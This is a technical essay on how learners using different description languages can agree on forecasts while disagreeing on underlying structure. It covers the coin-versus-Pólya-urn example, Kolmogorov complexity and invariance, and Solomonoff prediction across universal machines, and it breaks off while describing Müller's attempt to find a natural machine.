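# Predictive agreement and structural agreement between learners that use different description languages

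## Agreement on forecasts and agreement on structure

Two learners agree predictively when they assign the same, or nearly the same, probabilities to what they will observe. They agree structurally when the programs, models or hidden quantities behind those probabilities correspond under some stated kind of translation. Learners can agree predictively without agreeing structurally, and examples occur in statistics, causal inference, machine learning and the philosophy of physics. The difference matters because people also use models to explain what they observe and to work out what will happen if they intervene.

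### A coin and an urn

Alice and Bob watch a sequence of outcomes, each red or black. Alice thinks someone is flipping a coin with a red side, a black side and a fixed chance θ of landing red. She does not know θ, and she starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bob thinks someone is drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. The person then returns each ball after drawing it and adds a new ball of the same colour. This is called a Pólya urn, after George Pólya, who devised it.

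Suppose that 7 of the first 10 draws are red. Bob only has to count. His urn has gained 7 red balls and 3 black ones, so it holds 8 red balls among 12, and he forecasts red with probability 8/12. Alice has to average over all the coins she considers possible. For any particular sequence with k reds in n draws, her average is

∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

To forecast another red, she divides the value of this formula for k + 1 reds in n + 1 draws by its value for k reds in n draws. The ratio simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is again 8/12 for 7 reds in 10 draws.

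The two forecasts agree after every possible history, because after k reds in n draws Bob's urn always holds k + 1 red balls among n + 2. Neither Alice nor Bob will therefore gain any evidence against the other, however long they watch. Feller, in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, gives the general forecast for Pólya urns as (p + kδ)/(1 + nδ), where p is the starting share of the colour and δ is the number of balls added after each draw, as a fraction of the starting number. Bob's urn has p = δ = 1/2, which gives Alice's formula.

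Suppose someone forces the first draw to be red, by setting the coin down red side up or by picking out the red ball, and later draws proceed as usual. Alice learns nothing about the coin from this, so she forecasts red on the next draw with probability 1/2. In Bob's model, the red ball goes back with a second red ball, so the urn holds 2 red balls out of 3 and he forecasts red with probability 2/3. If the first draw had come up red without intervention, both would have forecast red with probability 2/3.

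*Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an intervention on such a sequence as fixing one outcome without changing the distribution of the hidden parameter, which is how Alice reasons. It also describes a more elaborate urn, in which an outsider swaps a drawn ball and the experimenter, unaware of the swap, keeps adding balls to match. The swap changes the urn's later dynamics, as it does for Bob.

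### Contagion or proneness

Statisticians ran into this problem when they studied industrial accidents. Feller describes two ways to arrive at the same distribution of accident counts. In the first, each accident raises a person's chance of having another, just as drawing a red ball from Pólya's urn raises the chance of drawing another red one. In the second, which goes back to work by Greenwood and Yule in 1920, each person has a constant accident rate, but the rates differ from person to person. A bad record then suggests that a worker is accident-prone, but past accidents don't make future ones more likely. As far as Feller could tell, none of the distributions then in use was enough to show that a phenomenon was truly contagious.

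The same ambiguity affects policy. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) describes a dispute about unemployment. One side held that a spell without work makes later spells more likely, so a short-term jobs policy also lowers unemployment in the long run. The other side held that people differ in their propensity to be out of work, so the policy has no lasting effect. Both sides can accept that people with a history of unemployment are more likely to lose work again, and still disagree about what the government should do.

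Heckman is more hopeful about settling such disputes than the coin and the urn would suggest, because his urn has a different rule. It gains red balls after a red draw and nothing after a black one. If it starts with one ball of each colour and gains one ball at a time, red then black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while black then red has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A coin of fixed bias, known or unknown, always gives the two orders equal probability, so an observer with long individual histories can tell this urn from a coin. This doesn't work for Bob's urn, which gives both orders probability 1/6. More generally, by de Finetti's theorem, any endless sequence of red and black draws whose probabilities don't depend on order can be described as tosses of a coin of unknown bias. When Heckman applied a flexible model to the employment of married women, he found that past work did affect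 current work for women past their childbearing years, and that estimates with poor controls for differences between people greatly exaggerated the effect. Observation can therefore sometimes settle the structure, depending on which rival descriptions are being compared.

A claim of predictive agreement has to state which observations it covers. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) hold that from a purely utilitarian point of view only the predictions matter, not the models, because decisions rest on the predictions. This is reasonable if "predictions" includes forecasts of what would follow each action the learner could take, but then Alice and Bob do not agree predictively, because they disagree about the forced draw. If the word covers only the undisturbed sequence, the view is wrong about anyone who can reach into the urn.

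### Forecasts, priors and hidden quantities

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines a predictor as a rule that takes any finite sequence of past outcomes and returns probabilities for the next one. A learner's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to observations after averaging over everything hidden. Alice and Bob reach the same predictive distribution in different ways.

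Alice's averaging is easier to follow with only two possible coins. Suppose she knows that the coin lands red either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time, and she gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. These weights are her prior. When she sees a red, she multiplies each weight by the probability of red under that possibility, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The new weights, 1/4 and 3/4, are her posterior. Her next forecast is the weighted average, 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 5/8.

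The bias θ is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain what is observed. Alice's draws depend on one another only because she does not know θ. If she knew it, past draws would tell her nothing about the next. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) makes this point and illustrates it with a two-layer scheme in which a coin flip before each draw determines which of two urns the ball comes from. If the coin is fair and one urn holds only black balls and the other only white, half the draws come out black. The same happens if each urn is half black and half white, and an observer who sees only the balls cannot tell which arrangement produced them, or even that there is a coin.

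To say how nearly two predictive distributions agree, one needs a measure of the difference, and the usual one comes from coding. An ideal code spends log₂(1/p) bits on an outcome of probability p. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. Codewords of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 bits suit these chances exactly, and announcing a winner then takes 2 bits on average. Someone who thought the horses equally good would use 3 bits for each. The extra bit is the KL divergence, the expected extra code length paid for using a distribution Q when the data follow P:

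D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are the same. Sterkenburg uses a related quantity called regret, which is the extra loss of one predictor over another on a single sequence. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two predictors gave that sequence. The average regret of Q relative to P, over data that follow P, is the KL divergence.

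The divergence between Alice's and Bob's forecasts is zero over any number of undisturbed draws. If the urn is real and someone forces the first draw to be red, Alice's expected log loss on the second draw exceeds Bob's by 2/3 × log₂(4/3) + 1/3 × log₂(2/3), or about 0.08 bits. A single run would therefore provide very little evidence, even though the two mechanisms have almost nothing in common. A hundred runs, each with a fresh urn, would yield about 8 bits of evidence for Bob on average, or odds of nearly 300 to 1.

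### Programs and the length of a description

A description language is the code, programming language or model class in which a learner writes its hypotheses and measures their length. Alice's language has coins with biases, and Bob's has urns with rules for refilling them. Theorists use computer programs to treat such languages in general. The standard idealised computer is the Turing machine, which has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape, and a program is an input that makes the machine print something. A universal machine can simulate any other machine when its input includes that machine's number in a standard list. Choosing a universal machine means choosing a description language, much like choosing between Python and LISP.

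The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a machine U, which Bédard writes as C_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. The first ten billion decimal digits of π look statistically random, and a code that uses 4 bits per digit needs 40 billion bits to store them, but a program of a few lines can print them by summing enough terms of the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …). The conditional complexity C(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine is also given y. A common variant, prefix complexity, allows only programs that mark their own end.

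All these lengths depend on the machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much. For a suitable universal machine U and any other machine T, there is a constant b such that

C_U(x) ≤ C_T(x) + b for every string x.

The proof puts an interpreter for T in front of the shortest program for x on T. The combined program runs on U and prints x, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives a version in which the universal machine reads e zeros followed by a one as an instruction to imitate machine number e, so the constant is e + 1. If T is also a suitable universal machine, the same argument works with T and U swapped, so the two complexities differ by at most a fixed number of bits. For example, the lengths of the shortest LISP and Python programs for a string differ by at most a constant that is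 the same for every string.

The theorem requires a "suitable" universal machine, one that can take the program it simulates as input with at most a constant number of extra bits. Bédard describes a universal machine that fails this condition because it requires the simulated program in unary, as a row of ones. A ten-bit program then takes more than a thousand symbols, and the overhead grows with the program's length, so no constant bounds it.

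The size of the constant is a more serious worry. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes that it can be arbitrarily large in practice. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to make any chosen long program's output simple by adding a rule to an ordinary language that lets a very short program stand for the long one. Kolmogorov's answer, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, was that "reasonable" machines should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that a text as long as *War and Peace* has a practically unique complexity. That may well be right for *War and Peace*, but ten draws from an urn fit into ten bits, so a constant of a few hundred bits can entirely determine which sequences of draws count as simple.

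Even when the constant is small, the theorem concerns only program lengths. It does not imply that the shortest LISP and Python programs for the same data work in the same way or use the same hidden quantities. Solomonoff predictors, which average over all programs, converge on the same forecasts on different machines if the source of the data is computable, but this does not imply that they agree on structure.

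### Four meanings of "same structure"

The strictest form of structural agreement is identity, where the two learners hold the same program, symbol for symbol, or the same latent variables with the same values in the same roles. Two copies of Alice satisfy it. It is usually too strict to be useful, because renaming a variable breaks it.

Sameness up to recoding allows for such changes, but the permitted recodings must be specified in advance. Suppose Carol shares Alice's coin model but tracks the chance of black, 1 − θ. Her model is the same as Alice's if the permitted recodings include swapping the colours. If she tracks the logarithm of the odds instead, the models are the same only if the list is extended to include that conversion. Permitting more recodings makes sameness easier to prove but less informative.

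Mutual determination doesn't require the list, only that each learner's latent variable be a function of the other's, at least approximately. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which one agent explains a run of numbers as rolls of a die with unknown bias, and the other explains them with a large neural network. The bias and certain activations in the network encode each other if each determines the other.

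The coin and the urn pass this test. As the draws go on, the share of red balls in Bob's urn settles towards a limit. Before the first draw, that limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and given the limit, the draws behave exactly like flips of a coin with that bias. Alice's θ and Bob's limit both equal the long-run share of reds, so each determines the other. Yet forcing the first draw to be red shifts the distribution of Bob's limit towards red and leaves the distribution of θ unchanged, because θ exists before the draws and helps to produce them, whereas the limit results from them. A translation between two sets of latent variables that is exact on undisturbed data can therefore fail when somebody intervenes.

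Short translation requires a short program that computes one learner's structure from the other's, and another for the reverse. Two structures can determine each other without meeting this requirement. For example, if the labels of a latent variable with a million possible values are shuffled arbitrarily, the old and new labels determine each other. But for a typical shuffle, the translation program has to contain the whole table matching old labels to new ones, which is about 18.5 million bits.

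The short-translation test can also be met for an uninteresting reason. As Bédard points out, C(x|y) is never more than a constant above C(x), because a program can ignore y and build x from scratch. The coin model and the urn model each fit into a few lines of code, so each has a short translation into the other that makes no use of the original. The test is informative only when the translation is much shorter than the models, and what counts as short still depends on the machine. Because so much depends on the choice of meaning, the meaning used is stated in each case below.

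## Forecasts of Solomonoff predictors on different machines

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that uses every program a computer can run and gives shorter programs more weight. Program lengths depend on the machine, so each universal machine has its own Solomonoff predictor, and two of them usually start with different forecasts. If a computable process generates the data, the forecasts converge with probability 1, and the expected total of their squared disagreements is finite. This guarantee is weak for short data sequences, and it does not cover the approximations that someone could run.

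### Random bits on the input tape

Take a universal machine that reads its input bit by bit and prints its output bit by bit, without ever erasing anything. Now feed it fair coin flips. The Solomonoff probability M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x. Coin flips spell out a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more, and that would fail to do so if they lost their last bit. The probability that the next bit is b, after x, is M(xb)/M(x).

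Two toy machines, far too simple to be universal, show how predictors on different machines can come to agree. On the first, the input 0 means "print zeros forever", 10 means "print ones forever" and 11 means "copy the rest of the input". After three zeros, its predictor forecasts another zero with probability (1/2 + 1/64)/(1/2 + 1/32), or about 97%. The second machine uses 0 for copying, 10 for zeros and 11 for ones, and its predictor gives another zero a probability of 90%. With more zeros, both probabilities approach 100%. If the data ever contain both symbols, only the copy instruction can produce them, and both predictors give each symbol a probability of 1/2 from then on.

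On a universal machine, some inputs start a loop that prints nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). A function that loses probability in this way is called a semimeasure. One distribution or semimeasure dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Theorists accept the lost probability because, as Sterkenburg explains, no computable probability distribution dominates all the others. Among the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, some dominate the whole class, including M. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the sequence stops, or rescale the forecasts to add up to 1. The bounds below hold either way.

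### From dominance to a bound on errors

Suppose a computable source μ generates the data. Some program then makes the machine turn its remaining coin flips into a sample from μ. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. The coin flips start with that program with probability 2^(−K(μ)), so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms gives log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ). The left side is M's regret relative to μ on x, in bits. Because the bound holds for every string of every length, it also holds for the average regret under μ, which is the KL divergence. The divergence over a long sequence is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual forecasts, so that sum is at most K(μ) bits, even over an endless sequence.

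Pinsker's inequality turns bits into errors. If the true probability of a zero is p and the forecast is q, then (p − q)² is at most (ln 2)/2 times the divergence in bits. Adding up over all steps gives

Σ E[(M(0|past) − μ(0|past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

This is Solomonoff's 1978 bound. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) states it for any predictor that dominates the source. Rathmanner and Hutter give a figure twice as large because they add the errors for both symbols. An infinite sum of squares is finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

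If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 347, so on average the forecast is off by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 steps. Hutter and Muchnik show that large overruns are unlikely, using a related measure of error, the Hellinger distance. Its expected total here is at most 693, and they show that the probability of the total exceeding 693 by 20 or more is at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

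M can predict well even when the source isn't exactly computable. A coin whose bias is an incomputable number has no finite program, but Rathmanner and Hutter show that M's expected extra code length exceeds that of any computable rule by at most roughly the length of the rule. Alice's formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is a short rule that learns the bias of any coin, so M also learns the bias.

### The same bound for two machines

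Let M₁ and M₂ be the predictors on two universal machines. For any three numbers, (a − c)² ≤ 2(a − b)² + 2(b − c)². If a and c are the two forecasts and b is the true probability, then

Σ E[(M₁(0|past) − M₂(0|past))²] ≤ ln 2 · (K₁(μ) + K₂(μ)).

Suppose the source takes 1,000 bits to describe on the first machine and 1,200 on the second. The first predictor's total expected squared error is then at most 347, and the second's is at most 416. The total expected squared difference between their forecasts is at most 0.693 × 2,200, or about 1,525. The expected number of steps on which they differ by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 152,500, and the expected number on which they differ by 0.5 or more is at most about 6,100.

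By the invariance theorem, K₁(μ) and K₂(μ) differ by at most the length of an interpreter, so an awkward machine raises the bound but cannot make it infinite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that Solomonoff induction therefore succeeds in the limit even for terrible choices of machine. But the bound does not restrict when the disagreements occur. For example, a source can produce a million zeros and then switch to something complicated, and most of the disagreement the bound allows between the two predictors may come after the switch.

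The bound also applies to differences between probabilities, so it can hide large relative disagreements about rare events, which matter in insurance, for example. From any universal machine U, we can build a machine V that first reads ten bits. If all ten are ones, V runs U on the rest of the input. Otherwise it prints zeros forever. V is universal because it can run every program for U with ten extra bits. After n zeros, U's predictor gives a one the probability M(0ⁿ1)/M(0ⁿ), while V's gives it M(0ⁿ1)/(1023 + M(0ⁿ)). If the zeros continue, both probabilities approach zero, and so does the difference between them. But because M(0ⁿ) is never above 1, the probability from U's predictor is always at least 1,024 times the probability from V's.

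### Sequences on which the forecasts never converge

"With probability 1" allows for exceptional sequences, and for some choices of universal M, these include sequences that look typical of the source. The usual definition of typical is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source if it passes every statistical test for that source that an algorithm can carry out, such as checking that the frequencies settle where they should. Hutter and Muchnik found a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, and a universal M whose forecasts on it do not converge to 1/2.

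The construction starts from any universal M. It defines a sequence α digit by digit, appending a 0 if M gives the string ending in that 0 no more probability than a fair coin would, and a 1 otherwise. It then defines a semimeasure ν that spreads a fair coin's probability over only the sequences that precede α in dictionary order. Wherever α has a 0, any sequence that precedes α and has matched it so far must also have a 0, since a 1 would put it after α. So ν forecasts that 0 with certainty.

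A second machine reads one bit and then either runs the first machine or generates a sequence from ν. Its predictor averages M and ν. At infinitely many of the zeros in α, ν has at least a fixed positive share of the weight, and M gives a one at least a fixed positive probability. The second predictor gives those zeros more probability than the first does, by at least a fixed amount, so their forecasts never converge along α. This happens even though every program for the first machine runs on the second with only one extra bit.

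In his 2018 thesis, *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg used the construction to prove that for every universal machine there is another machine, and a sequence on which the two machines' predictors give forecasts that do not converge. In his 2026 chapter, he states the result more strongly, for each pair of predictors. It can't hold for each pair of machines, because a machine that flips all its input bits before using them has the same predictor as the original machine.

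Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that every universal mixture, meaning a weighted average of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, fails to converge on at least one Martin-Löf random sequence. Convergence on all such sequences therefore can't be a reason to prefer one weighting of the hypotheses over another. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition. Hutter and Muchnik found a predictor that does converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it does not dominate all the semimeasures that M does.

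These failures should not matter for ordinary processes. A fair coin produces α with probability zero, and no algorithm can print it, because computing its digits requires solving the halting problem (deciding which programs eventually stop). Lattimore and Hutter also report that all universal predictors converge on sequences that pass a stricter set of tests, including tests that require a solution to the halting problem. Even on α, where the two predictors disagree forever, their total log losses never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, because each predictor dominates the other.

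### Short data and the choice of machine

The choice of machine matters more when there is little data. Suppose the first eight bits are all zeros and someone wants the predictor to forecast a one next. They can change V so that it prints eight zeros followed by endless ones unless its first ten input bits are all ones. After eight zeros, the new predictor gives a one a probability of more than 99.9%. Every source can still be described with at most ten bits more than on U, so the bound on total squared error rises by less than 3.5. If the ninth bit is a zero, the new predictor makes exactly the same forecasts as U's from then on.

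Neth (*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, 2022) connects this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to things that are either green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds seen so far fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Which hypothesis has the shorter program depends on what the machine treats as basic.

Once two machines are fixed, their forecasts converge as a computable source supplies more data. But Sterkenburg points out that if the data are fixed first, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to them "can be literally anything", depending on which machines one then picks.

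Rathmanner and Hutter accept that a machine can be chosen to predict any continuation of a short sequence, but they reply that real learners don't start from short sequences. A learner can put its background knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the new data. The combined sequence is long, so the choice of machine should hardly affect the forecast. They also give a bound on future errors that replaces the source's full complexity with its complexity given the data so far, and adds a term for the number of observations and a constant. Their example is a source that keeps repeating a single image that takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows errors on the order of a million. After the learner has seen the image once, the new bound allows very few, because the rest of the sequence only repeats data the learner already has.

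This is a good reply if the machines are chosen in advance and neither has a strange rule built in, but length alone isn't enough. V could be changed again so that it runs U on the input after the first ten bits, but flips every output bit after the billionth unless those ten bits are all ones. Each machine can still imitate the other with a short interpreter, and the two predictors give identical forecasts for the first billion bits, however much science those bits contain. If U's predictor then gives the next bit a 99% chance of being zero, V's gives it about a 99% chance of being one. By dominance, V's predictor can never fall more than ten bits of log loss behind U's. A mistake of this size adds about 6.5 bits to the gap, so it can't happen twice. But one confident mistake may be enough to matter, so the reply needs some reason to exclude machines like V.

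### Approximations that someone could run

No algorithm can compute a Solomonoff predictor's forecasts exactly. An algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the right forecast, but Sterkenburg stresses that later estimates need not be better than earlier ones, so the user never knows how close the current one is. Proponents answer that the predictor is an ideal that practical methods can approximate, for instance by limiting how long each program may run.

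Neth argues that this answer conflicts with the appeal to convergence. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that, for any computable predictor, an opponent can construct a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, the opponent computes the predictor's forecast and writes down a symbol that is no more likely than the alternative under that forecast. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. A second computable predictor may give the same sequence positive probability. The theorem that makes Solomonoff predictors converge doesn't apply to two predictors that differ in this way.

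In Neth's example, one predictor always forecasts 1/2, and the sequence that defeats it can be all zeros. Another always gives zero a probability of 1. If only zeros appear, their forecasts of another zero stay at 50% and 100% forever. Both can count as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as one for a suitable machine and suitable limits on the computation, because the machine can be built to run only that method within those limits.

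Proponents of Solomonoff prediction can't use convergence to answer the worry about the choice of machine while also using approximation to answer the worry about computability. They could accept only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, but Neth replies that this would rule out some computable sequence from the start, when the theory was meant to be able to learn all of them. They could also say that their real probabilities are Solomonoff's and that the approximations are just tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have probabilities that no computer can calculate. Even if it could, two learners can compare only the forecasts they produce.

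Neth's argument removes the guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't show that reasonable approximations will disagree in practice. Two programs that both search the short hypotheses first, with generous time limits, will probably both find the pattern in a string of zeros. Sterkenburg complains that the theory gives no basis for judging which approximations are better in the short run, and that arguments for a particular machine or approximation closely resemble arguments for particular assumptions about the data. That seems right. If two computable learners end up with the same forecasts, it will be because the data come from a source that both learners' assumptions allow, and Solomonoff's theorem can't guarantee that.

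## Winning programs on different machines

A Solomonoff predictor's forecast is an average over many programs, so two predictors can make the same forecast while giving most of the weight to different programs. The convergence bound does not rule this out. Programs for different machines rarely match symbol for symbol, so it is more useful to treat them as the same if they carry out the same algorithm, meaning the same steps in the same order. By this standard, two predictors can disagree forever about which program is best.

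### Odds that the data never change

A program gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to the data. For a program p that prints the string x and stops, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the posterior weight as

Pr(p | x) = 2^(−|p|) / m(x),

where |p| is the program's length in bits and m(x) is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that print x. The term m(x) is the same for every program that prints x, so the odds between two such programs depend only on their lengths. Programs that run forever behave in the same way. While two of them agree, each new observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the odds stay where they started.

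Suppose two programs print the binary digits of π forever. The series program sums 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …). The polygon program follows Archimedes, who bounded a circle between polygons with more and more sides. On machine U, the series program is 100 bits long and the polygon program is 110. Machine V has a built-in square root, which shortens the polygon program to 101 bits, while the series program takes 112. U's predictor therefore starts with odds of 2^10 (1,024 to 1) in favour of the series program, and V's starts with odds of 2^11 (2,048 to 1) in favour of the polygon program. After a billion digits of π, both predictors forecast the next digit almost perfectly, but their odds between the two programs are unchanged because both programs print the same digits.

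If a change of machine alters no algorithm's length by more than c bits, it alters the odds between two algorithms by a factor of at most 4^c. In the example, c is 12 and the odds differ by a factor of 2^21, or about two million. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a study of trained predictors that approximate Solomonoff's, derives the same limit for the change in a single hypothesis's weight and notes that the factor may be large because it grows exponentially with the interpreter's length. With a 500-bit interpreter, the limit is about 10^301. Those 500 bits add less than 350 to the bound on the total squared difference between forecasts, so a change of machine can completely reverse a preference between algorithms while hardly affecting prediction.

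The odds between two programs that give probabilities also stay fixed when both give the data the same probability. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) distinguishes the deterministic programs in Solomonoff's sum from samplers, which use the rest of their input as random bits. A programmer could write Alice's coin and Bob's urn as samplers. The two samplers would agree on the probability of every sequence of undisturbed draws, so whichever is shorter on a given machine would remain more probable after those draws.

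If two programs only nearly agree, data can shift the odds between them, but sometimes not by much. Troiani and Murfet construct a sampler that approximates a Bayesian model by starting with a rough value of the hidden parameter and refining it as the output grows. For a broad class of models, the probability the sampler gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact model's. If a program for the exact model started with a lead of 1,024 to 1 over this sampler, the data could not reduce that lead below about 200 to 1.

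### Computing one shortest program from another

*The Algorithmic Regulator* also gives a reason to concentrate on the shortest programs. Given x, all the programs at least k bits longer than the shortest have a combined weight of at most C·2^(−k), where the constant C depends on the machine. The shortest program therefore always has a substantial share of the weight, so it is reasonable to call it the winner.

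There is a good argument that the winners on U and V agree after all. Let p be the shortest program that prints a finite string x on U and then stops, and let q be the shortest one on V. A short program can compute q from p as follows:

1. Run p on U to get x.
2. Count the bits in p. This gives K_U(x), the complexity of x on U.
3. Add a correction to get K_V(x), the complexity of x on V. By the invariance theorem, the correction is a whole number between −c and c for some constant c, so it takes about log₂(2c + 1) bits to write down.
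4. Run every program of length K_V(x) on V in parallel, one step at a time, and stop when one of them prints x.

The search must succeed, because at least one program of that length prints x. If several do, Bédard defines the shortest program as the fastest of them, which is the one the search finds first. The translation contains interpreters for U and V, the instructions above and the correction, and none of these grows with x. The same procedure translates q into p. Bédard proves the single-machine version, where the shortest program for x contains the same information as x together with x's complexity.

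This is better than the short translations between the coin and the urn, which were short only because the models were short. If p is a million bits long, the translation may still need only a few hundred bits. By the test of short translation, p and q agree very closely.

But the translation uses only p's output and length. Suppose the output is the first billion digits of π, and that the series program still wins on U and the polygon program on V when both include an instruction to stop. The translation runs the series program, keeps the digits and the program's length, and then tries more than 10^30 candidates until it finds the polygon program. It ignores how the series program calculates π, so a list of the digits and the length would work just as well. An ordinary compiler would convert the series program step by step into a program for V, but the result would be the longer program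 that V's predictor ranks far below the polygon program.

The argument therefore shows that the winners contain the same information about x, but not that they work the same way. A stricter test could limit the translation's running time, which would rule out a blind search. It could also require each intermediate result in one program to correspond to an intermediate result in the other. The argument also works only if x is finite. If x were infinite, step 4 would never stop, because no finite amount of output can confirm that two programs will agree forever.

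The agreement is even weaker when programs can use earlier data. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) considers programs that turn one string y into another string x. Suppose x and y are unrelated random strings of a million bits each. One program contains x, ignores y and prints x. Another contains a string z that marks the positions where x and y differ, and it recovers x by flipping those bits of y. Both programs are about as short as possible. Anyone who has y can compute either program from the other, but without y, knowing one doesn't help in finding the other. A theorem by Andrei Muchnik shows that some program of nearly minimal length is always easy to compute from x alone, but that program need not be the shortest on a particular machine.

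### One predictor with many sets of hypotheses

Two machines can make exactly the same forecasts and still have different winning algorithms. For example, a machine W could be identical to U except that it runs the polygon algorithm when it reads U's 100-bit series program, and the series algorithm when it reads U's 110-bit polygon program. W still gives the same output as U for every input, so the two predictors are identical, but W's odds are 1,024 to 1 for the polygon algorithm. In the formal theory, U and W are even the same machine. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) defines a machine as a set of input-output pairs, regardless of how it computes the outputs.

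The choice of hypotheses is also not fixed at the level of probability distributions. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that feeding coin flips to universal machines produces exactly the same class of predictors as taking universal mixtures, which average over the full list of semimeasures. This result is the core of what Sterkenburg calls the representation theorem.

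To get from a machine to weights, group the programs by how they begin. On a universal machine of the usual kind, every program that prints anything starts with a codeword for some machine Tᵢ and continues with an input for Tᵢ. Therefore

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of codeword i) · Pᵢ(x),

where Pᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ prints a string starting with x on random input. This is a weighted average, with short codewords providing the large weights. To get from weights to a machine, write each weight as a sum of powers of 1/2 and hand out codewords to match. A hypothesis with weight 3/8, for example, gets a two-bit codeword and a three-bit codeword, because 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8. The machine that reads these codewords is universal, and its predictor is the weighted average. So choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing prior weights, and almost any weights are available.

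Many different sets of weights can also produce the same predictor. Suppose that under hypothesis A every draw is red, under B every draw is black, and under C a fair coin decides at the start whether all draws are red or all are black. C is the average of A and B, so moving weight from C equally to A and B doesn't change any forecast. One learner gives A, B and C weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Both forecast red on the first draw with probability 1/2. If it is red, both are then certain that every later draw will be red, but the first learner gives A a probability of 80% and the second gives it 60%. Later draws won't change these probabilities, so the learners will keep disagreeing about A even though their forecasts are always the same.

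The full list of semimeasures contains averages like C, including averages of everything on the list. Sterkenburg uses these averages to rewrite the weights of Solomonoff predictors. Hutter had argued that weights of 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the complexity of i, a hypothesis's number in the list, are optimal because they dominate all other permitted weights. Sterkenburg showed that every Solomonoff predictor can be written with weights that have this property, so the property cannot single out a best predictor.

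He also showed that the coin flips need not be fair. Any computable source of random bits works if it gives every codeword a positive probability and every individual infinite sequence a probability of zero. With a biased coin, longer programs can outweigh shorter ones. If the coin lands on 1 two-thirds of the time, the input 1111 has probability 16/81, or about 20%, while the shorter input 00 has probability 1/9, or about 11%. Yet across all universal machines, the biased coin produces exactly the same class of predictors as the fair one. Some machines that aren't universal also produce these predictors.

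Sterkenburg takes this to undermine the popular view that Solomonoff's predictor vindicates Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. In his 2026 chapter, he adds that the predictor's reliability comes from dominance, which doesn't depend on how anyone writes the predictor down. A learner that actually ran programs on fair coin flips would favour short ones, and a defender of the popular view could cite this. But that preference is a fact about how the learner works, and someone who saw only its forecasts could not discover it.

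### The search for a natural machine

If there were one natural universal machine, everyone could agree to use it and the disagreement about odds would disappear. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find a natural way to weight the machines. He compares an ordinary machine with a bad one. The bad machine prints a particular string of a million random bits when its input is 0. Otherwise, it reads a 1 and then behaves like the ordinary machine.

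Müller reasoned that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The bad machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. He defined a random walk over universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and its behaviour on the remaining input defines the next machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. Machines that the walk visits often in the long run would count as natural, and averaging over them would give probabilities that don't depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

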